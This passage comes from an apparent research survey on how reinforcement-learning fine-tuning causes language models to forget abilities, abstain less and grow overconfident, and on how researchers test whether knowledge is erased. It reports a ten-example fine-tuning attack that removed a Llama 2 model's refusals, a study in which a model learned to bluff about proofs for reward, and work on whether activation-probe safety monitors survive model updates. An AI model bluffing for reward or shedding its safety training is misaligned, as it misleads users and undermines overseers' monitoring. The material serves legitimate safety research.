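| 4 billion | 59.5 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 44.9 |
| 8 billion | 59.7 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 51.0 |

RL again did less damage than SFT, although SFT was at a disadvantage here because it trained on answers without reasoning. The averages combine gains and losses. In the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, from 51.2 to 39.7, and the score on RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs of everyday scenes, from 68.2 to 47.6. It raised the score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, from 56.9 to 65.1.

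These results show that RL can damage abilities outside its training tasks, but not how much damage one narrow fine-tune would do. The smaller models trained for 2,700 steps on five different tasks in sequence, and the scores for other abilities come only from the end of that sequence. Larger models may also respond differently. The learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ lies between the rate that did no clear harm to Gan and colleagues' web agent and the lowest rate that clearly harmed it.

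The reward may have contributed to the losses too. It deducted half a point from any answer under 20 words, to stop the models from collapsing into very short responses. This penalty could have taught them to write long answers even on benchmarks that call for a word or a number. Luo and colleagues did not test the penalty separately.

The prompt had a large effect on scores even without training. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model found 3.3% of the routes when asked for a direct answer and 20.8% when asked to reason first. On medical images, reasoning first lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 48.7%. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored below the 4-billion-parameter one on six of the eleven outside benchmarks, which suggests that those scores also depend on more than ability.

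### Knowing when not to answer

Benchmarks that give credit only for correct answers don't measure the ability to abstain, which means declining to answer a question that has no definite answer or lacks necessary information. Abstaining helps avoid harm. For example, an agent that can't tell whether a folder is shared should ask before deleting anything.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets to test whether models abstain from questions they cannot answer. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less often on average than their ordinary counterparts, but both had learned to reason by imitating examples, so this figure does not measure the effect of RL. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage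 of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the stage of RL with verifiable rewards reduced abstention.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models by RL on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and to 8% afterwards. All four models gave it less often after training, on factual questions as well as mathematical ones.

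The reward explains the drop in abstention. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard but answerable problem. One guess is correct, five are wrong, and two attempts admit ignorance. The correct guess gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +2.65 and every other attempt −0.38. Admitting ignorance scores the same as a wrong answer, but guessing sometimes succeeds and abstaining never does, so training discourages abstention rather than merely failing to reward it. A limit on steps can similarly discourage an agent from checking who uses a file.

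A model that abstains less often can still notice that information is missing. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions from the same six families. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to answering, yet they typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their written reasoning and then continued. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem can't be solved but fail to say so.

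### Confidence

A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on mathematics and tested on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The researchers measured overconfidence by grouping the answers by confidence and averaging the excess of confidence over accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was there before RL.

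Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward, arguing that the policy with the highest average reward must put all its probability on one correct answer. This is too strong, because a policy that divides its probability among several correct answers earns just as much. But the gradient does tend to concentrate probability on the correct answer that was already more likely, as in the earlier example with answers A and B. A model that has learned to concentrate its probability can be just as certain of a wrong answer to an unfamiliar problem.

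Ma and colleagues tested two existing methods that add calibration to the reward for correctness, and found that both improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Their own method, DCPO, has the model state its confidence after answering and rewards that statement separately from the reasoning. The target for the stated confidence is based partly on the share of the group's answers that were correct, which is less noisy than the correctness of a single answer. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.435 before training to 0.128, and it matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

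A model's stated confidence can be accurate on average but uninformative for individual answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that, even after calibration training, models mostly state the same few confidence values whether their answers are right or wrong. Its method instead trains the relative probability of two reserved tokens as the confidence measure, which improved both accuracy and calibration.

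### Remedies

Researchers had seen RL reduce some abilities well before verifiable rewards became common. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with RL from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. OpenAI reported lower scores on several public benchmarks, including HellaSwag and tests of reading comprehension and translation. It called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing training on pretraining text into the RL.

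Lin and colleagues later found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise of the remedies they tried. Averaging has since been less reliable. Harmon and colleagues took three models trained on reasoning examples or code and averaged each with its starting model. One improved slightly, one got worse, and one often repeated words without reaching an answer.

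**Replay** means adding material that exercises an old ability to the new training. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their mathematics problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" as the response to them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary RL. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems, but stayed at 72% on another set. A smaller model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data.

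The new habit also spread to factual questions, with refusals on an unanswerable set rising from 9% to 99%. But the answerable tests were all in mathematics, so part of this increase could reflect a general habit of refusing factual questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports such over-refusal in its SFT model, which refused unanswerable questions most reliably but also had the highest rate of mistaken refusals among the trained models. RL with a reward for abstaining gave a better balance.

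A reward can restore a model's ability to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions.

**KL penalties** don't require anyone to choose which ability to protect, but they usually measure drift only on the new task. Luo and colleagues argue that drift should be measured on the old task, where the forgetting happens, and they prove a limit on forgetting that does so:

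$$|J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $J_{\text{before}}$ and $J_{\text{after}}$ are the average rewards on the old task before and after the new training. $B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. $\bar{D}$ is the average KL(old‖new) per token, measured on the old model's answers to old prompts.

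The proof has three steps. First, the average reward can change by at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of answers. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between whole answers. Third, the KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, or $H\bar{D}$ on average.

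The bound is very loose for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, an average divergence of 0.001 per token limits the loss to 1.01, but the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a divergence below about 0.00001 per token. The bound therefore supports measuring drift on old tasks, but it gives no practical threshold for safety.

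Luo and colleagues also tested an ordinary KL penalty on the new task. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the five tasks and its average score on the outside benchmarks.

| Method | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
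| GSPO with protected weights (CPO) | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

They conclude that the penalty does not reliably reduce forgetting, but their figures are more favourable to it. The penalty cut the decline after training from 10.9 points to 6.5 in this model, and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the smallest one. But the smallest model also learned much less with the penalty and finished two points lower than without it. Results for KL penalties in Gan and colleagues' web agent and in Chen and colleagues' runs were similarly mixed.

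**Protected weights** are the basis of Luo and colleagues' own method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO). For small changes, the divergence on an old task is approximately

$$\bar{D} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \tilde{\theta}_k)^2$$

where $\tilde{\theta}_k$ is a weight's value after the old task, $\theta_k$ is its current value, and $F_k$ measures how sensitive the old answers are to it. (The formula ignores interactions between weights.) Computing $F_k$ would require the old data, so CPO assumes that the weights that moved most during the old task are the ones that matter most to it. After each task, it adds the 2.5% of weights in each matrix that moved furthest to a protected set, or 10% in the smallest model. It then penalises further movement of those weights in proportion to its size.

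Luo and colleagues justify the assumption with a proof for plain gradient descent, but they trained with a form of Adam, which makes step sizes more alike. Their comparison of different versions is better evidence. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final average of 56.2, hardly better than GSPO alone. Penalising the square of the movement gave 57.4, compared with 67.3 for CPO. A squared penalty barely resists small movements, which can add up to a large change when many weights move.

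The model trained with CPO averaged 64.3 on the outside benchmarks, compared with 59.5 for the untrained model, but its RealWorldQA score fell from 68.2 to 49.4, almost as far as under GRPO. Its MathVista score rose from 56.9 to 73.9. Luo and colleagues suggest that the gains come from skills the model learned on one task and kept through the next.

CPO also gives no protection during the first RL task, because it chooses which weights to protect based on how they moved in earlier tasks. It would therefore make no difference to a developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model on a single narrow task. In later tasks, it protects unrewarded knowledge only where that knowledge depends on weights that an earlier task moved.

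## Whether missing knowledge is erased or only harder to reach

QwQ-32B's lower scores on sports and film questions could mean that the model no longer stores the right answers, or that it stores them but fails to produce them. Researchers need tests beyond benchmark scores to tell which.

### Three recovery tests

Researchers can ask the question more explicitly, sample many answers, or retrain the model a little and ask again.

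| Test | If the right answer returns | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| More explicit prompt | The model stored the answer, or knew enough to work it out | Another prompt might still work |
| Many samples per question | The answer still has some probability, though it may be a lucky guess | Its probability is too low for that number of samples, or zero |
| Brief retraining on data without the tested answers | The model still stored the answer and had lost access to it | The answer is gone, or the retraining was too short or of the wrong kind |

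In all three tests, success is better evidence that knowledge survived than failure is that training erased it.

The most explicit prompts reproduce the text from which a model probably learned a fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models each article up to the point where the fact appears. If a model could usually supply the fact, they counted it as stored. They also asked plain questions about the same facts, in different phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. Models therefore often fail to recall facts they have stored, so a failure after RL is evidence of a change only if the model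 could answer before.

Repeated sampling looks for answers that have become unlikely. If the right answer has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 47% chance of appearing in 128 samples, so its absence is weak evidence that the knowledge was erased. On a question with four choices, random guessing finds the right answer at least once in 16 samples 99% of the time, so one correct answer does little to show that the knowledge remains. Repeated sampling works best on open questions with many possible answers. Even then it can miss stored knowledge, since *Thinking to Recall* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model can encode a fact and still not produce it in large-scale sampling.

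Retraining can show whether knowledge was erased or only harder to reach, but only if it does not teach the answers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) studies ways of deliberately removing concepts from models. It retrains the edited models on paragraphs that discuss the removed concept but leave out the answers to the test questions, and it treats any recovery as a sign that the editing suppressed the information without removing it.

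Another option is to teach the forgotten fact again and measure how quickly the model learns it. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, did this with invented facts in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For comparison, the model also saw other names and answers equally often but never learned which belonged together. After further training made the model partly forget the facts, it relearned them faster than it learned the comparison facts. Relearning them took about 18% fewer updates than learning entirely new facts. Because the saving is so small, the test needs many facts and a matched comparison.

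*ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models by RL on a sequence of single mathematics problems and found that retraining on an earlier problem could suppress abilities learned since. Each retraining test should therefore start from a fresh copy of the model.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the retraining test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about the same people, until it answered almost all the questions correctly. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell to about 10% within 150 steps.

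To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in this training. They retrained each copy on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and the final copy reached 96%. The model could not have learned one person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it must have kept the facts it was failing to produce. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. Freezing the model's lowest layers during the new training raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

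They also reproduced an attack on a Llama 2 chat model in which ten training examples reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because a model might learn to refuse from ten examples even if it had kept nothing from its earlier safety training.

Kotha and colleagues restored lost capabilities by changing the prompt. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* and argue that the knowledge is hidden because learning many similar facts at once shifts all the model's activations in a common direction, which favours the new answers on every question. Suppose the model gives Boston, the right answer to an old question, a score of 6, another old answer 3, and the best new answer 2. If the shift adds 5 to every new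 answer, the best one scores 7 and the model gets the question wrong. Boston still scores higher than the other old answer, and subtracting the shift makes it the top answer again.

Palit and colleagues tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters. When they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Recall recovered even though the training data contained none of the old facts. When the new facts were about the makers of real products, recall never recovered. They suggest that the shift persists in this case because it remains useful, since the kind of product gives a clue to its maker. Yet in both cases, removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size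 had no effect. A model can therefore fail to recover old facts through ordinary training even though most of the knowledge is still there.

A reward for passing tests also favours certain outputs across many prompts, so RL could plausibly cause a similar shift. But Zheng and colleagues and Palit and colleagues studied only supervised training, so neither result shows that RL does.

### From hidden to erased

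Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output but could still interpret them for far longer. The slow decline in interpretation that follows is a real loss, and how soon it begins depends strongly on the learning rate.

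The number of steps needed to suppress a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number needed to damage its representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as many steps and damage a hundred times as many. Suppression comes from updates that push weights consistently in one direction, while damage comes from random pushes. Weight decay could make the damage happen sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could delay or prevent it.

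Luo, Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model pretrained on English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100. It recovered its French immediately if French text returned to the training data by about step 100, but relearned much more slowly if the text returned later. A recovery test therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested. If the same rule holds for RL, its usually lower learning rates should favour hidden knowledge over erased knowledge, but Luo, Lee and colleagues leave RL to future work.

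### Recall in released reasoning models

Some evidence suggests that RL makes stored facts easier to reach. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared eight pairs of models from, by their count, five families. Each pair had an instruction-tuned model and a related reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on questions about general facts, patent codes and medical codes.

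The reasoning models usually did better when asked directly. Zhang and colleagues then used a "structured" prompt, in which they told the model to recall related facts or a code's general category before answering. The table shows accuracy on the medical codes, based on the most common answer from three runs.

| Model pair | Instruction-tuned: direct | Instruction-tuned: structured | Reasoning: direct | Reasoning: structured |
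|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1% | 71.7% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 77.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.2% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 50.5% |

For DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the gap shrank from 23.7 points with the direct prompt to 7.5 with the structured one, a reduction of about two thirds. For Qwen3-235B, the gap changed partly because the structured prompt lowered the reasoning model's score. Comparing the instruction-tuned model's score on the structured prompt with the reasoning model's score on the direct prompt avoids that problem. By this measure, the structured prompt closed at least about 65% of the gap in each of the eight pairs, and all of it at the top of the range.

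The instruction-tuned models therefore knew more than their direct answers showed, but not necessarily the exact codes. The medical questions are multiple-choice, and in one example the right answer involves a urinary catheter while the others involve the eye, the joints and the heart. A model could answer it knowing only that codes beginning with 57 concern the bladder. The general-knowledge questions are better evidence because they require an open answer. On those questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.0% and R1 51.3% with the direct prompt, and both scored 56.9% with the structured prompt.

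Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models are better at following a hierarchy. They gave DeepSeek-V3 and R1 two patent codes and asked for the nearest category containing both. Depth was the number of steps up the hierarchy from the two codes to that category, and the score combined how many of the intermediate categories the model named and whether it put them in the right order. At depth 2, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 led from depth 4 onward, by 0.107 at depth 6. Each depth had only 20 questions, but a larger test on Wikipedia categories showed the same reversal, with V3 ahead by 0.083 at depth 2 and R1 ahead by 0.054 at depth 6. Reasoning models thus seem to do better only on facts that take several steps to reach, and they may be worse at the simplest lookups.

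A comparison of activations appears to support the idea that training changed access to knowledge more than its storage. For each of 100 medical codes, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B and its variants a question about the code and a statement of its meaning. They then measured the cosine similarity between each variant's activations and the base model's, where 1 means the activations point in the same direction.

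| Variant | Questions | Statements of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 0.808 | 0.892 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training changes how models process questions but leaves their representations of facts intact. However, the difference in the reasoning model is only 0.011, and it is almost the same in the instruction-tuned model, so it is not specific to RL. The statements also contain the answer, so similar activations show only that both models process a stated fact in much the same way. A model could do that without being able to supply the fact itself.

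### Training that rewards recall

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that released models differ in more than RL, so they also ran controlled experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions it had got wrong, about facts that never appeared in a large text collection they used as a stand-in for its pretraining data. They tested it on 208 questions about facts that were common in that collection, which the model had also got wrong in three attempts. The training questions covered relations such as directors and genres, and the test questions covered different ones, such as composers and capitals.

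The model answered 21 of 208 test questions correctly (10.1%) after RL, but only two after SFT on the same training questions. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 7.05% with RL and 0.64% with SFT. The starting score was zero by design because the researchers chose questions the model had already failed three times, so it could have answered a few correctly on a fourth attempt without any training. The SFT result suggests this effect is small. The RL reward required only that an accepted answer appear somewhere in the response, so training may also have encouraged longer responses that mentioned more candidates.

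Fresh samples accounted for most of the gain. GRPO reached only 3.37% when it reused samples from the original model, and 7.69% when it refreshed them once per pass through the data. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers reached 9.62% when samples were always fresh. This fits the earlier finding that training on current samples matters more than learning from failures.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) told the models to answer with a single short phrase, without written reasoning. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. The table shows accuracy on test questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

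| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.6% | 49.6% |

The average relative gain across three question sets and the three smaller models was about 27%. RL made little difference on SimpleQA, a harder set on which those models scored about 5% or less before RL.

Part of the measured gain may come from clearer answers. Another language model graded the responses, and Yang and colleagues checked its grades against people's on 100 responses from before RL and 100 from after. The number accepted rose from 45 to 59 with the model grading, but only from 56 to 64 with people grading. The samples are too small for a reliable correction, but they suggest that RL also taught the models to phrase answers in a way that the grader was more likely to accept.

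RL mostly raised the probability of answers that the models could already produce occasionally. Among test questions that a model had first answered wrongly, RL corrected about 52% of those whose right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, compared with 6% to 13% of those whose right answer had never appeared. One or two samples after RL were often as good as 16 or 32 before it, but with 256 samples the original models nearly caught up.

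The most useful training questions were those whose correct answer had not appeared in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all of it. The model can still produce these answers during training. If each has a probability of 0.1%, sampling five answers for each of 1,800 questions would produce about nine correct ones in one pass through the data. GRPO reinforces a rare correct answer strongly, giving it an advantage of +2 when it is the only correct one in a group of five, compared with +0.5 for each correct answer when four are correct. The model can then produce that answer more often in later passes.

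### Facts that no reward touches

The facts tested in these controlled runs were absent from the training questions, but the models were still rewarded for recalling facts. The runs therefore show that RL can improve access to stored facts when recall is rewarded, but they leave open whether RL preserves facts that never affect the reward. In the shared-folder example, a model trained to answer factual questions might get better at naming who uses a file, but a model trained only to pass tests is not rewarded for this.

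Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, come closer to this case. They asked four reasoning models factual questions with and without the instruction to "think step-by-step". The instruction improved recall by an average of 0.8 points but lowered mathematics scores in three of the four models. Ma and Hewitt infer that RL on mathematics and code had not taught the models to reason well about facts. They did not test the models from before that training, so their results cannot show whether the training worsened recall.

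Ma and Hewitt also trained GPT-OSS-20B by RL on trivia questions. Its trivia score rose by 27.1 points when the answer had to match exactly, but by only 9.9 when another model first extracted the answer from the response, so much of the 27.1-point gain came from the answer's format. Its mathematics score also rose, although the reward did not involve mathematics. The training used a KL penalty and changed only a small adapter, which may have limited any damage.

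To test directly whether knowledge is erased or only harder to reach, researchers could choose questions that a model answers reliably, train the model by RL on code alone, and apply the three recovery tests to the questions it then gets wrong. Running the same tests on facts that the original model never knew would show how many correct answers come from guessing. To test knowledge of consequences, the questions would need to cover how actions affect other people, such as who loses work when an agent deletes a shared file.

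## What probes read before and after training

The recovery tests all depend on the model eventually giving the right answer. A linear probe is applied to the model's activations instead, so it can detect knowledge that no prompt brings out, including knowledge the model doesn't use.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes shared folders from private ones. The researcher writes prompts about both kinds, labels them, and runs the model on each. At a chosen layer and token, the activations form a list of numbers $x$. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, learns one weight for each number, and its score for a prompt is

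$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A positive score counts as "shared". Only $w$ and $b$ change during this training, and the model stays as it was. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts.

A probe can succeed by recognising words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on XSTest, where both kinds contain the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in a request about killing a person and in another about killing a Python process. Each test used a type of wording that was absent from the probe's training data.

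Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy or AUC. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "shared" prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen "private" one. Random scoring gives 0.5, a perfect probe reaches 1, and a probe below 0.5 tends to rank private prompts above shared ones.

Chance accuracy depends on the number of possible answers. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models prompts that list pairs of words, such as "lock" with "balance", followed by filler text and a question about one pair. The answers came from a pool of 25 words, so a blind guess is right 4% of the time. A probe that detected only which words appear in the prompt would be right 10% of the time if the prompt lists ten pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha use this higher baseline.

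Another useful baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text classifier reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On harmful and harmless prompts from a different benchmark, it reached 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of that benchmark's harmless but alarming requests, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

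### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers train a frozen probe once, on the original model, and apply it unchanged to later versions. They train a new refitted probe on each version. The two kinds of probe can give very different results for the same model.

Suppose the activations for shared and private folders form two round clouds of points, with centres two standard deviations apart. Further training rotates the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ and changes nothing else. The frozen probe still measures along the old line, where the centres are now only $2\cos\theta$ apart. For bell-shaped clouds, its AUC is

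$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Rotation | AUC of the frozen probe | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |

At 90° the frozen probe performs at chance, although the model distinguishes the folders as well as before. A frozen probe can therefore fail because the model now encodes the information in a different direction. A drop in a refitted probe's accuracy is a stronger sign of loss, because a linear rule can no longer extract the information as well. Even then, the information may still exist in a form that no linear rule can read, or the probe may have had too few training examples.

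A refitted probe's success can also hide a change. Researchers often standardise the activations first, dividing each number by its standard deviation. If a feature shrinks to a hundredth of its size, this step can restore it, but the model's later layers may not make the same correction. Li and colleagues found the same gap in small networks between what a linear rule could recover and what a new readout could learn.

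### Which updates break a frozen probe

Developers who use probes as safety monitors may keep the same probe when they update the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how well frozen probes work after such updates, using two models and four kinds of probe, which detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, reduced the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning with small adapters caused such a loss in 43% of tests, or 54% when the model was also quantized.

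Most of the information was still in the activations but had moved. In 42 checks, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also learned a linear map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, using pairs of activations for the same unlabelled prompts. With this map, the frozen probes met the repair criterion in all 111 cases that needed repair, either by regaining at least half of the lost AUC or by reaching an AUC above 0.70. Because the map was learned without labels, it could not have supplied the distinction that the probes detected.

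The damage depended heavily on the kind of information. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, while probes for refusal lost that much in 8%. Duan suggests that specific details may lie in directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than the directions that hold broad themes. If so, fine-tuning might also easily displace the difference between a shared and a private folder, though none of these updates used RL.

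Tsatsos found much less damage. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The table above shows why a rotation of this size has little effect on AUC. These results conflict less with Duan's than they appear to, because Duan's refusal probes, the most stable of the four kinds, also used XSTest.

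In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested one model per family from SimpleRL-Zoo, a collection of models trained by RL alone on mathematics problems. The models' activations on XSTest had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, an angle of about one degree. The frozen probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. This is good evidence that those runs preserved the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which the reward did not involve. Tsatsos does not generalise from this result because the models changed too little to test whether a probe still works after larger changes. Other RL runs do alter activations enough for this to be a concern.

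### Probes during reinforcement learning

One such run produced Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code by applying GRPO on code directly to a pretrained model. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested its public checkpoints on the word-pair task. With ten pairs in the prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 training steps, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no trend. The model seems to have kept the information but used it less.

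A further comparison complicates that reading. Over GRPO training on a coding reward, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's score fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the frozen probe's loss. The refitted probe's drop of 0.072 is almost as large as the drop of 0.080 in correct answers. If this comparison is right, the information was not clearly better preserved than the correct answers were.

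Ravulapalli and Chadha do not reconcile the two results. They give the number of pairs per prompt only for the first result, and the settings differ in other ways. The first result used five checkpoints and 300 trials. For the second, they report a correlation of −0.893 for the refitted probe, which is impossible with five checkpoints, and the accompanying statistics match seven checkpoints.

The claim of no trend rests on only five checkpoints, so a real decline could easily go undetected. With five, an exact rank test can reach the usual 5% level only if accuracy falls at every step, which gives a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. If one neighbouring pair is out of order, the p-value rises to 0.083. The fall in correct answers is also uncertain, since it is only about twice its standard error if each figure comes from 300 separate trials. The safest conclusion is that RL on code changed how the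 model encoded the pairs and may also have made them somewhat less accessible.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* reports less change in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on school mathematics. The researchers inserted an arithmetic mistake into an early step of a correct solution, for example by adding 3 to a number. At each of 13 checkpoints, they refitted a probe to detect the mistake from the activations at a later step that depended on it. The AUC for detecting that mistake stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range no wider than the uncertainty of the individual values. The same method could detect change at the final answer, where a probe trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones reached an AUC of 0.93, but it was near chance at the intermediate steps.

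The earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL, so the study has no comparison with the model before RL. Noticing arithmetic mistakes also helps a model earn the reward in mathematics. The probe's stability is therefore weak evidence about unrewarded knowledge.

A reward that favours false answers is a harder test. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model could answer "derivable" and give a proof, or "underivable" and list everything that does follow. It also received a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, so it could earn reward by bluffing. The untrained model's lists passed the check 77% of the time. If a bluff earns the same reward as a list that passes, an honest attempt earns on average 77% as much as a bluff, so training favours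 the bluff.

In runs where honesty collapsed, the model called at least 80% of underivable statements derivable. But on the easier version of the task, a linear probe fitted before RL could still distinguish derivable statements from underivable ones. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived than success with a refitted probe would be, because the probe was not adjusted to the new model. The result resembles the two-weight network that lost its readout but kept most of its encoding. However, knowing which statements were derivable could still help the model earn reward, since valid proofs of derivable statements were rewarded separately.

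Longer training could change these results. In SFT experiments by Luo, Lee and colleagues, representations outlasted behaviour but eventually declined. They declined on the same schedule even when the team altered the loss to stop pushing down outputs that were already unlikely, which supports the team's explanation that random pushes cause the decline. If the same is true of RL, probe results that stay flat for 2,400 steps could still decline in a much longer run.

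### Changes at each stage of training

OLMo 2 7B has public checkpoints from after SFT, after training on preferred and rejected answers, and after a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards. Ravulapalli and Chadha used them for the word-pair task. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested the same model on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and whether a negated statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true.

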